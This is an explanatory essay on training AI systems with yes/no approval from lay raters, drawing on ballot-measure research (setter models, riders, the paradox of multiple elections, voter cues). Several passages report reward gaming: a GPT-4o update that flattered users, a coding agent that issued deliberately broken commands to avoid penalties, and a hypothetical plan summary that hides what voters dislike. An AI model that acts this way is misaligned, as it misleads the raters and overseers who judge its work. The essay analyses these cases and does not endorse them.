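# What ballot measures show about training AI on mass yes/no approval

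## What would it mean to train an AI system on yes/no votes from the public?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but no particular tendency to be useful or safe. Developers then show people samples of the model's output, record which ones they approve of, and adjust the model to produce more like those samples. These people have mostly judged short outputs, such as chat answers or summaries. AI systems now also propose long and complicated actions, and the people who must approve them often know little about the subject.

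Citizens have long voted yes or no on proposed laws through ballot measures, though few of them are experts in subjects like insurance regulation or water bonds. Political scientists have spent decades studying how well voters do. Their research is the best human evidence on whether AI developers could trust yes/no votes from large numbers of ordinary people as the score that a system learns to raise.

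Suppose an AI system draws up a plan for a city's water supply that includes a new reservoir, leak repairs, higher charges for heavy users and borrowing to pay for it. A thousand residents read a summary and vote yes or no. The residents are lay raters, meaning people who judge a proposal or an AI output without expert knowledge of its subject. Their votes, taken individually or as the share voting yes, are the approval signal. The AI system is the proposer, as a legislature or an initiative's sponsor is on a real ballot. If the residents vote no, the city keeps its current water system, which is the status quo.

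### From votes to a trained system

Say 620 of the thousand vote yes. That settles what residents think of one plan, but training requires a score for plans that nobody has voted on yet. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output and then scores outputs during training. It takes in the text of a plan and returns a number, r, which the logistic function turns into a probability:

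P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

A score of 0 means an even chance of a yes. If the reward model predicts the water vote exactly, the plan scores ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. A plan that 90% of residents would approve scores about 2.2, and one that most would reject scores below 0.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded votes as closely as possible. The penalty is −ln P(yes) for each yes vote and −ln(1 − P(yes)) for each no vote. A confident mistake gets a large penalty: if the model predicts a 90% chance of yes, the penalty is 0.1 when the resident votes yes and 2.3 when she votes no. The developer needs votes on many plans, because votes on a single plan, even a thousand of them, only show how popular that plan is. Votes on a thousand different plans might reveal that residents dislike higher charges and will put up with a reservoir.

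*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the more common version of this step, in which a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. The developer then fits the reward model to the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a comparison of two terrible plans can look the same as a comparison of two excellent ones. Yes/no votes set the overall level of the scores, because a score of zero means that half the raters would rather keep the status quo.

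In the last step the developer trains the proposing system to raise r, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. The quantity to maximise is

average r − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the system's present probabilities for its outputs lie from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, a system can gain score while losing things that the score leaves out, grammatical text among them.

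The developer's choice of β strongly affects how much the trained system favors popular plans. The best system under this objective produces each plan with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the starting system would propose two plans equally often, one with 62% approval and one with 90%, then with β at 1 the trained system proposes the more popular plan about 5.5 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the same votes produce a ratio of about 26 million to one, so the less popular plan effectively never appears.

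Reward models also become less accurate over time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, repeatedly refitting the reward model on new judgments from annotators (people hired to rate outputs). A version fitted to data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on the September batch but 57.5% of the time on a batch from late December, where a coin toss would give 50%. For judgments that annotators made during live conversations, agreement fell from 60.8% to 51.3%. A city that collected its thousand votes once and trained on them for months would probably have the same problem, because training changes the plans.

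Developers can also train a system without a separate reward model. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains the system directly on outputs labeled desirable or undesirable, without paired comparisons. For each output, it measures how much more likely the output has become since training began, using the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It compares that number with a reference point, an estimate of how far the system has drifted overall from where it started. Training pushes the number up for desirable outputs and down for undesirable ones, and the push fades when the number is already far from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable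 examples. They made most of their labels by splitting preference pairs in two, so their results don't show how well mass voting would work. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, a newer family of text generators.

KTO counts votes differently from a reward model, which keeps the share of voters who said yes. In the water vote, 620 labels raise the plan's probability and 380 lower it. If yes and no labels have equal weight, the net effect depends on the margin between them. This is close to majority rule, because a plan with 51% approval is pushed in the same direction as one with 90%, only less strongly. If a developer weighted each no twice as heavily as each yes, a plan would need more than two-thirds approval for its probability to rise.

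### What part lay ratings play now

Human approval is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two other kinds of training. One uses verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer against a known solution. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a second AI model applies to each output. Experts write some of these rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks has outperformed using either alone.

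Some training now uses no human preference data. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) improved a model's creative writing this way, and lay raters, who were used only to evaluate the results, chose the new model over the old one 70.5% of the time. But training with rubrics has its own problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who applied a rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without one preferred the model before training.

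Developers who still use human ratings usually get them from people they have hired and instructed. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that the training aims at the values in a written constitution. At Meta, Nie and colleagues made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and gave users' behaviour a supporting role, because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried five user signals and kept two, thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select training examples. They say it is an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

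The nearest thing to the water vote also comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users left on its answers. Users left one on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction, using the same kind of yes/no loss as above. An answer without a heart counted as a no, whereas on a ballot a voter has to mark the no. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use, so the reward model predicted approval very well.

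Hearts were only part of the training. Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and scored both with reward models fitted to annotators' judgments. It then added hearts with a weight of at most 0.3. At the maximum weight, hearts rose 28% in a live test, but the helpfulness score fell and the word "bye" appeared in about four times as many answers. Han and colleagues advise against approving a new model on predicted hearts alone, because hearts mostly capture a positive tone.

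Other companies describe similar mixtures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company rewards. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, goes further than most. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining the company's coding agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. But those users are programmers judging code in their own projects, and Cursor tests every new version before release.

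None of these developers describes training on mass lay votes alone or asking the public to vote on complex plans. Existing training methods would work for such votes, though. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) fitted a reward model to people's choices between candidate plans for repairing harm, whereas earlier reward models had mostly scored chat answers. Evidence on how large numbers of lay people judge complicated proposals with a yes or a no has to come from elections.

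### What a ballot measure is

A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional change that citizens accept or reject by a yes/no vote. Matsusaka (2025) describes three routes to the ballot in the United States. An initiative is a law or amendment that citizens propose by collecting enough signatures, for example 5% of the number of votes cast in the previous general election. A veto referendum also starts with a petition, but it asks voters to repeal a law that the legislature has already passed. The legislature itself puts most measures on the ballot, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the law requires it. Almost every state, for instance, requires voters to approve amendments to the state constitution.

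Who writes the proposal varies a good deal, and so does the cost of getting it before voters. In California, a sponsor needs at least $8 million to qualify a statewide measure, according to New America's *A Case for (Responsibly) Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States*. Voters choose between the sponsor's final text and the status quo, without seeing the drafts the sponsor discarded.

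All 50 states use ballot measures from the legislature, and 26 allow initiatives or veto referendums. New America considers the process for citizen-initiated laws usable in only 21 states. Treisman (2026) reported in *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* that voters across dozens of states decided 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, on subjects from wealth taxes to guns and abortion. Most American cities allow local initiatives too. The United States has never held a national vote on an issue, but Switzerland has voted on hundreds of national initiatives, and almost every democracy holds referendums of some kind. The evidence therefore covers a wide range of proposals, many of them at least as technical as a water plan.

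### Two standards for a good vote

To ask whether the residents voted well on the water plan is to ask one of two things.

A resident's vote meets the informed-choice standard if she would have voted the same way had she understood the plan, with her aims and interests unchanged. Matsusaka has this standard in mind when he argues that voters can be competent without knowing the details of a law, because endorsements from groups they trust can lead them to the vote that serves their interests.

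Under the independent-quality standard, a plan is good if it does well on measures that don't depend on the vote, such as whether the reservoir will last through a long drought, whether the borrowing will cost roughly what the plan claims, and whether the water will be safe to drink.

A vote can meet one of these standards and fail the other. An 80-year-old resident who fully understands a proposed reservoir may still reject it because its benefits are 40 years away. Her vote meets the informed-choice standard, but it fails the independent-quality standard if the city would otherwise run out of water. Her neighbour misreads the summary, thinks the plan will cut his bill, and votes for a sound plan that he would have opposed had he understood it. The two standards also need different evidence. Researchers applying the informed-choice standard must work out how a voter would have voted with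 more knowledge, perhaps by comparing her with similar people who know more. The independent-quality standard requires proposals for which somebody can establish the right answer.

New America cites a well-known finding by Matsusaka that states with citizen-led measures were 18% more likely to have policies that match the median voter's preferences. This is good evidence that votes move policy towards what people want at the time. Votes will also do this when people want something because of a misunderstanding.

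Which standard a developer should care about depends on why it is asking people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters answer as the system's designers would, and the designers may overrule them whenever they like. In the evidence model, raters provide information the designers lack. In the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the population. Public votes on a water plan could plausibly be evidence or authority, and Coyne argues that the choice between them should change whom the developer asks, how it words the question, and how it checks and counts the answers.

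If the residents supply evidence about whether the plan will work, the developer should ask people who know something about water whether they think it will. Agreement among them is a good sign. Coyne regards a simple majority verdict as defensible here, on the old argument that many fallible judges can be more reliable together than individually. The 380 no votes then look like errors. If the residents instead supply evidence about what the city wants, the raters should be a representative sample, and disagreement among them is not a defect. The finding is then the 62% itself, and a developer who records only a yes loses the fact that more than a third of the city objects.

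If residents have authority, they are asked whether the city should adopt the plan, and their answer binds the developer even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne calls such a group a mini-legislature and thinks it must be a random or representative selection. How to count its votes is then a question of fairness, with majority rule as the usual starting point. He also warns about developers who advertise one role for the public and practise another. A company could announce that the public had decided while quietly keeping control of the result, and so appear to have handed over responsibility.

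Under the usual training formula, a reward model fitted to yes/no votes estimates the share of people who would vote yes, as a poll would. Training then pushes the AI system to keep raising that share, all the way up to 100%. On a ballot, 51% and 90% usually have the same legal effect, so a sponsor who is sure of winning has little reason to seek more votes.

### Where the comparison is weak

Voters live with the result of a ballot measure. If the measure is about water supply, for example, they will drink the water and pay the charges, which gives them some reason to think before they vote and also a reason to favour their own street. A hired annotator in another country doesn't have either of these reasons.

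Ballot campaigns also usually have two sides, though seldom equal ones. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies contributed $205 million in California to support a measure letting their drivers work as independent contractors, and labour unions raised $19 million against it. The unions still had the money and motive to point out the measure's faults. Matsusaka sees a real danger when one side has no money at all, and proposes giving that side a minimum of public funding. A rater who reads an AI system's plan will often have only the system's own account of it, which puts her in the same position as a voter who hears only from the funded side.

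Voters also judge far fewer proposals than AI training requires. The 2026 total is 146 statewide measures, whereas Han and colleagues' training run had roughly five million answers to score (about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four candidate answers per prompt). No electorate could vote on that many, so the reward model scores nearly all of them, and any error in it affects far more decisions than a mistake at one election.

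Finally, a trained system adapts to the votes. Sponsors of ballot measures also learn from defeat, but they take years, whereas Cursor's cycle takes five hours. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example in which their coding agent issued an invalid command. Those examples could not earn a bad score, so training came to favour deliberately broken commands on tasks where the agent was likely to fail. The engineers noticed and began counting broken commands as failures. In the water vote, the equivalent would be a summary that leaves out whatever residents have tended to vote against, and residents who read only the summary could not tell that anything was missing.

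## How much can a yes/no vote tell the system that made the proposal?

A resident who understands every detail of the water plan can still only vote yes or no on it. Her vote shows whether she prefers the plan to the city's current system, but not whether she wanted a smaller reservoir, which part of the plan she disliked, or how much she cared. Economists and political scientists have studied these limits since the 1970s, often by assuming that voters are well informed and asking what can still go wrong.

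### One proposal against the status quo

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a vote on public spending in which one official or group, the agenda setter, decides what goes on the ballot. Voters can't amend the proposal or put up a rival one. If they reject it, the law determines how much is spent instead. Each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The setter, who might be a school superintendent, wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters want.

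Suppose the vote is about the size of a reservoir. The median resident, who has as many people wanting a smaller reservoir as wanting a larger one, would like a size of 5, and she minds a reservoir that is too small as much as one that is too large by the same amount. If the city has no reservoir, the status quo is 0, and she will accept any size up to 10, because 10 is no further from 5 than 0 is. (Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes.) A proposer who wants the largest possible reservoir can ask for 10 and win, though the median resident wants half that. If the city already has a reservoir of size 4, nothing above 6 will pass. If it has one of size 5 or more, no enlargement will pass.

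The proposer gains from a bad status quo because voters are stuck with it if they vote no. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, once a new bridge is clearly worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But in their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that every voter would prefer something cheaper.

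A yes vote therefore means "better than the status quo". It doesn't mean "the best plan available".

Unlike the superintendent, an AI system trained only on approval isn't rewarded for a bigger reservoir in itself, but its score doesn't lead it to the median resident's favourite size either. Suppose a city with no reservoir has five residents, whose favourite sizes are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each accepts any size up to twice her favourite, so every size above 0 and up to 6 gets all five votes. A token reservoir of size 1 earns the same approval as one of size 5, the median resident's favourite, so something other than approval must settle the size. If the developer also rewards low cost, the system will tend towards the token reservoir, and if the developer also rewards capacity, it will go to 6 or beyond.

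### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on Oregon's school districts, which needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, plus 6% a year. It varied widely, for reasons mostly unrelated to what voters wanted in the 1970s, and in many districts it was zero. The model predicts that districts with lower limits end up with higher budgets.

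Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 of these districts in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with fallbacks just below that level proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, as would be expected if the threat of closed schools made voters more willing to approve a budget.

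Other results fit the original model less well. Above $211, proposed budgets rose with the fallback, but the model predicts that they fall. The model also implies that budgets should barely pass, because a setter who knows the voters will ask for the most they will accept. First proposals won about 53% of the vote on average, but the spread was wide and 42 of the 111 lost, so the setters were evidently guessing what voters would accept. Voters also behaved as if their schools received no state aid, and Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30%.

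A later change in Oregon's law provided a cleaner test. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost its budget vote could still spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (*The twilight of the setter?*) found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. So the effect of the status quo seems well established, at least for school budgets.

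It is less clear that proposers generally push voters to their limit. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To get predictions from it, a researcher has to assume what the setter wants, what voters know and whether they look ahead.

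An AI developer can learn little from approval rates without a record of what raters thought would happen if they said no. For example, voters who expect their city's pipes to fail soon without repairs will approve nearly any repair plan.

### Hidden proposals and repeated ones

So far the residents have known exactly what is on the ballot. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) assumes that they know the status quo but are unsure what the proposal contains. Their votes then depend on what they expect it to contain, so moderating the actual proposal gains the proposer no votes, and her best strategy is to propose exactly what she wants.

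Suppose the median resident thinks the proposed reservoir is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 12. On average it would be about 3 away from her favourite size of 5, while having no reservoir is 5 away, so she votes yes. (Real voters who are unsure tend to lean towards no.) A proposer who wants a reservoir of 12 then gets it, and 12 is the worst size on the scale for her. Lupia's (1991) dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, showed more generally that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for their least preferred outcome.

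He also ran laboratory elections. When participants learned nothing about the proposal, the option that a fully informed majority would have chosen won 55% of 40 elections. When everyone had full information, it won 92.5% of 40 elections. In another 80 elections, participants learned only that the proposer had paid to put the proposal on the ballot, and that option won 86% of the time. The payment helped because nobody pays a large sum for a trivial change. Voters who were nearly satisfied with the status quo could infer that the proposal would change too much for them. An AI system can produce a plan for almost nothing, so raters can't infer from a plan's existence that it would make a large change.

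AI systems can also make proposals repeatedly. In a simple model with 100 units to share, three districts start with 30 each and the proposer starts with 10. The proposer puts a series of new divisions to a majority vote, and each one that passes becomes the status quo for the next vote.

| | District A | District B | District C | Proposer | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | |
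| First vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 | A and B |
| Second vote | 32 | 0 | 1 | 67 | A and C |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C |

Every step wins two votes to one, and every district ends up far worse off than it began. These districts don't look ahead, but doing so would not necessarily protect them. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to earlier votes, and voters who anticipate what she will do. They proved that she gets her favourite outcome wherever the status quo starts, under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings where policies have several dimensions or voters are dividing something. Their model describes a legislature with a single setter. It would apply to an AI system only if the system had some aim besides approval and each approved plan became the new status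 quo.

### Riders and single-subject rules

A plan can also pass with something in it that most people oppose. Suppose every resident values the reservoir at +3, but the plan also exempts one large factory from water charges, and every resident values that clause at −2. The package is worth +1 to each of them, so it passes unanimously. Americans call such a clause a rider. A proposer could add a rider worth almost −3 to every resident and still win, and a reward model trained only on this vote would give the whole plan, rider included, a high score.

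Many American states try to prevent this with a single-subject rule, which limits each initiative to one subject. Its effect depends on how broadly judges define a subject. In 1982 the California Supreme Court upheld a measure that dealt with bail, school safety, rules of evidence and payments to victims, reasoning that all of it served the rights of crime victims. In 1999 the same court removed a measure from the ballot because it combined cuts to legislators' pay with a new way of drawing electoral districts. The rule can therefore stop a sponsor from combining two plainly unrelated proposals, but it does much less to stop a rider on the same subject, such as the factory's exemption, which concerns water charges like the rest of the plan.

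### Voting on each part separately

The obvious remedy is to split the plan and let residents vote on each part. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that this can produce a combination that nobody voted for. Three residents vote on a reservoir, leak repairs and a treatment plant:

| | Reservoir | Repairs | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Yes | Yes | No |
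| Second resident | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third resident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) |

The city builds all three, though no resident voted for all three.

Brams and colleagues examined the votes of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. None of them voted for the combination that won in the county, which is unsurprising given 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The result for three environmental bond measures on the same ballot is more troubling. Majorities approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination. About 26% voted for all three and 25% for none.

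This outcome isn't necessarily bad. Separate majority votes choose the combination that agrees with voters on the largest number of decisions. In the example with three residents, building everything agrees with each resident on two decisions, for a total of six. Building only the reservoir and the repairs agrees with the first resident on all three decisions but with the others on just one each, for a total of five. If the value of each project doesn't depend on whether the others are built, all three residents can reasonably regard the result as a compromise.

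Voting on each part separately can fail when the parts depend on each other. Suppose each resident voted for two projects because she thinks the city can afford two, and everyone believes that paying for three would bankrupt it. The same votes now approve all three, which every resident ranks last, below building nothing. *A problem with referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that majority votes on separate questions can select a result that everyone likes less than every alternative, and reports a real example of such a paradox from an internet vote. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that concern about total cost is enough to create this dependence.

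Lacy and Niou found that voting on the parts in sequence prevents the worst of these outcomes. The residents would approve the reservoir and then the repairs. Knowing the money had run out, they would then unanimously reject the plant. But if they voted on the plant first, they would build it, so whoever sets the order still has much power. Vote-trading works too, though Lacy and Niou note that both methods suit legislatures better than referendums.

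A developer who asks lay raters about complex plans faces the same problem. Votes on whole plans let riders pass, while votes on separate parts don't capture how the parts fit together. Asking people to choose among all the combinations avoids both problems but soon becomes impractical, since a plan with ten optional parts has 1,024 versions.

### Why a bare no is hard to learn from

If residents reject a plan with ten parts, they may object to any one part or any combination of parts, which leaves 1,023 possibilities. A rejection can even hide strong support for most of the plan. In 1846 the US House of Representatives considered giving President Polk $2 million to negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico, and members attached a ban on slavery in any land acquired. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of what 172 members wanted. These members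 preferred the money without the ban to no action by about three to one, but preferred no action to the money with the ban by 107 to 65. If the only record had been a vote rejecting the package, no one could have learned from it that most of them supported the money itself.

Oregon school officials seem to have learned little from losing budget votes. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote in 1971, 16 put the same budget to voters again, and three asked for slightly more. Only 10 cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues found no convincing statistical link between the size of a defeat and the next proposal, though they had few repeat elections to study. Officials may also have had a good reason to resubmit the same budget. In a Michigan district, voters rejected a budget and then passed the identical one after more women with school-age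 children turned out.

AI models get more chances to revise than school officials do, and researchers can measure how well the models use those chances. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. In the binary-feedback condition, the model saw its earlier attempts and learned only that they had failed. For comparison, the same models also made up to five attempts with no memory of the earlier ones.

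One set of tasks required specialised knowledge and had many criteria. One task, for example, was to review a podcast against 18 requirements. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that each model's first answer failed and measured how many of them its best later answer met. They pooled the results from five models, with 30 tasks each.

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
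| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by an AI model without the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by an AI model with the grading rubric | 73.8% |

Neither binary feedback nor a critique from an AI model that had not seen the rubric did better than starting again, so longer feedback is not enough if the critic doesn't know the criteria. A critic with the rubric doubled the share of repairs, but it was in effect passing on part of it. Lay raters have no rubric for a water plan.

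Programming tasks gave a different result. This table shows how often each model solved a problem from the HumanEval Pro benchmark within five attempts.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

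Knowing that its code had failed helped Sonnet considerably because, Yen and colleagues explain, it could reason about why. It also gained 17 points from binary feedback on a second coding benchmark, while DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed. More capable models may benefit even more from binary feedback in programming. But greater ability helped little on the specialised tasks, because a model can't deduce a requirement that nobody has mentioned the way it can find a bug by rereading its code. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, repaired 36.9% of failed criteria with binary feedback and 37.2% without it.

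A water plan probably falls between the two. After a no vote, an AI system might find an error in its cost estimates, but it would find it harder to guess that residents objected because the reservoir would flood a cemetery.

These experiments test feedback during a single task. Unlike in training, the models did not change between attempts. Each had at most four rejections to learn from.

### Learning more from many votes

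One yes/no vote carries at most one bit of information, and only about half a bit if the developer already expects 90% of people to say yes. The best reply to the worry that this is too little is that training can draw on thousands of votes about different plans. The share of yes votes on a plan also gives much more detail than a single vote. If a thousand randomly chosen residents vote, that share is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell a plan with 62% support from one with 70%.

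A developer can work out what residents think of each part of a plan by comparing approval shares across plans, without anyone having to explain their vote. If 80% approve the reservoir alone and 62% approve it with the factory's exemption, the exemption evidently reduces support. The score r is 1.39 for the reservoir alone and 0.49 for the package, so the exemption lowers it by 0.9.

The comparison works only if some plans include the reservoir without the exemption. If the two always appear together, even a million votes will show only what residents think of the pair. With ten optional parts whose effects add up, the developer must estimate 11 numbers, one for each part and one for the starting level. This requires votes on at least 11 suitably different combinations. If any two parts might affect each other's value, there are 45 more numbers to estimate. The total of 56 is still far smaller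 than the 1,024 possible combinations, but the developer has to vary the parts deliberately.

The proposed sizes also need to vary, and some must be unpopular. The five residents with favourites from 3 to 7 all approve any reservoir up to 6, so votes on small reservoirs reveal very little. A reservoir of 8 gets four votes, 10 gets three, 12 gets two and 14 gets one, because each resident approves sizes up to twice her favourite. A developer could use these votes to work out all five favourites and find that the median is 5. This works only if residents dislike a reservoir that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount, which the developer would have to check in some other way.

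The status quo must vary too, or at least appear in the data. The median resident approves a reservoir of size 6 in a city that has none, but rejects it in a city that already has one of size 5. A reward model given only the text of the plan would average these answers and be wrong in both cities.

Even well-chosen votes are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Suppose 620 residents each gain $10 from a plan and 380 each lose $1,000. If everyone votes in their own interest, the plan gets 62% of the vote, and it would get the same share if each loss were only $1. A developer could learn more by testing versions that compensate the losers, since the sum needed to change a resident's vote shows roughly how much the plan costs them.

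Training reduces this variety because it makes unpopular proposals rare. New votes then cover only a narrow range of popular plans, which reveal the least about what residents dislike or where their support ends. A developer who wants to keep learning must keep asking about plans people will probably reject. Ballot campaigns offer little guidance on this, since hardly anyone would pay to qualify a measure just to find out why it loses.

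## Can people who know little vote as if they were well informed?

Most of the residents so far have known what is in the water plan. Real voters often don't, but Matsusaka argues that they can follow groups they trust. A resident who has read nothing about the plan may still have heard that her tenants' union, which has studied it and shares her goals, opposes it. Political scientists call the union's position a cue, a shortcut that a voter uses instead of learning about the proposal.

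### Five rival insurance measures

The classic evidence comes from California, where voters in 1988 faced five competing measures on car insurance. Premiums were rising fast and the legislature was deadlocked. Among other changes, three measures limited lawyers' fees and two promised discounts to good drivers. Neither political party backed any of them. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurers, who passed some of their money through groups that appeared to represent consumers.

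Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to ask Los Angeles voters what the measures would do and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. He then compared the votes of well-informed people who knew the industry's position with the votes of two poorly informed groups, one that knew it and one that didn't.

The table shows how many percentage points separated each poorly informed group from the well-informed one. The last two columns come from a reanalysis 25 years later, which scored voters' knowledge differently.

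| Measure | Knew the cue | Didn't know it | Knew the cue (rescored) | Didn't know it (rescored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

In Lupia's version, knowing one fact about the insurers almost closes the gap between voters who know little and those who are well informed. But his measure of knowledge was flawed because it gave points for skipped questions. He asked four questions of the form "Which of these measures would do X?", with 20 boxes in all to tick or leave empty. Voters earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left empty, and he classed those with at least ten points as well informed. Only 7 boxes needed a tick, so a voter who skipped all four questions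 would have scored 13 and counted as well informed, while one who admitted that she didn't know would have scored zero.

Only about 3% of voters gained points from questions they had skipped. Guessing was a bigger problem, since about half of simulated random guessers were classed as well informed. The reanalysis added a point for each right tick, subtracted one for each wrong tick and ignored empty boxes, which cut the share of guessers classed as well informed to about 5%. Lupia's pattern still holds under this rule but is less striking, because the gaps for people who knew the cue grew to between 3 and 8 points, compared with 11 to 36 for people who didn't.

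Knowing the industry's position seems to have mattered more than knowing about the measures. Under either scoring, voters who knew only the industry's position voted more like the best-informed group on all five measures than did voters who knew a lot about the measures but not the industry's position.

This still compares different people, and those who knew where the insurers stood may also have differed in other ways. It also uses the votes of well-informed people as the standard, with no check that those votes served the voters' aims. Lupia's questions covered the main provisions of each measure, but a voter could answer all four correctly without knowing what would happen to her premium.

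### When a voter can learn from a speaker

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later worked out when a cue should help. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) sets out their model. A voter chooses between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that one of them is better or worse for her. She is unsure whether the speaker knows the answer and whether the speaker wants what she wants.

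Suppose a resident thinks there is a probability b that the water plan is better for her than the status quo, and a probability c that the tenants' union shares her interests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the union certainly knows the answer, and that it would lie if its interests opposed hers. If it endorses the plan, her probability that the plan is better becomes

bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c))

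If b is 50% and c is 80%, the endorsement raises her probability to 80%. If c is also 50%, her probability stays at 50%. Lupia and McCubbins proved that in their basic model a speaker can persuade a voter only if she thinks the speaker more likely than not shares her interests and there is at least some chance that the speaker knows something. Her earlier opinion also matters. If c is 80% but she began 80% sure that the plan was bad, the union's endorsement would only bring her to even odds.

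Three outside forces can make up for a lack of shared interests. The first is a penalty for lying that is larger than the speaker's gain from the lie. The second is verification, which the model represents as the probability that the voter hears the truth whatever the speaker says. If the resident thinks there is only a 30% chance that the union is on her side, but a 60% chance that a newspaper will correct any false statement, then the chance that she hears the truth is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. The third is costly effort. A group that spends millions on a campaign shows that it cares about the result, even if its advertisements are worthless.

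All of this explains when a voter will believe a speaker, but not when she should. For a cue to improve her vote, her beliefs about the speaker must also be correct. If she is 80% sure that the union shares her interests and the true probability is 20%, she will follow advice that is wrong four times out of five, which is worse than voting by coin toss.

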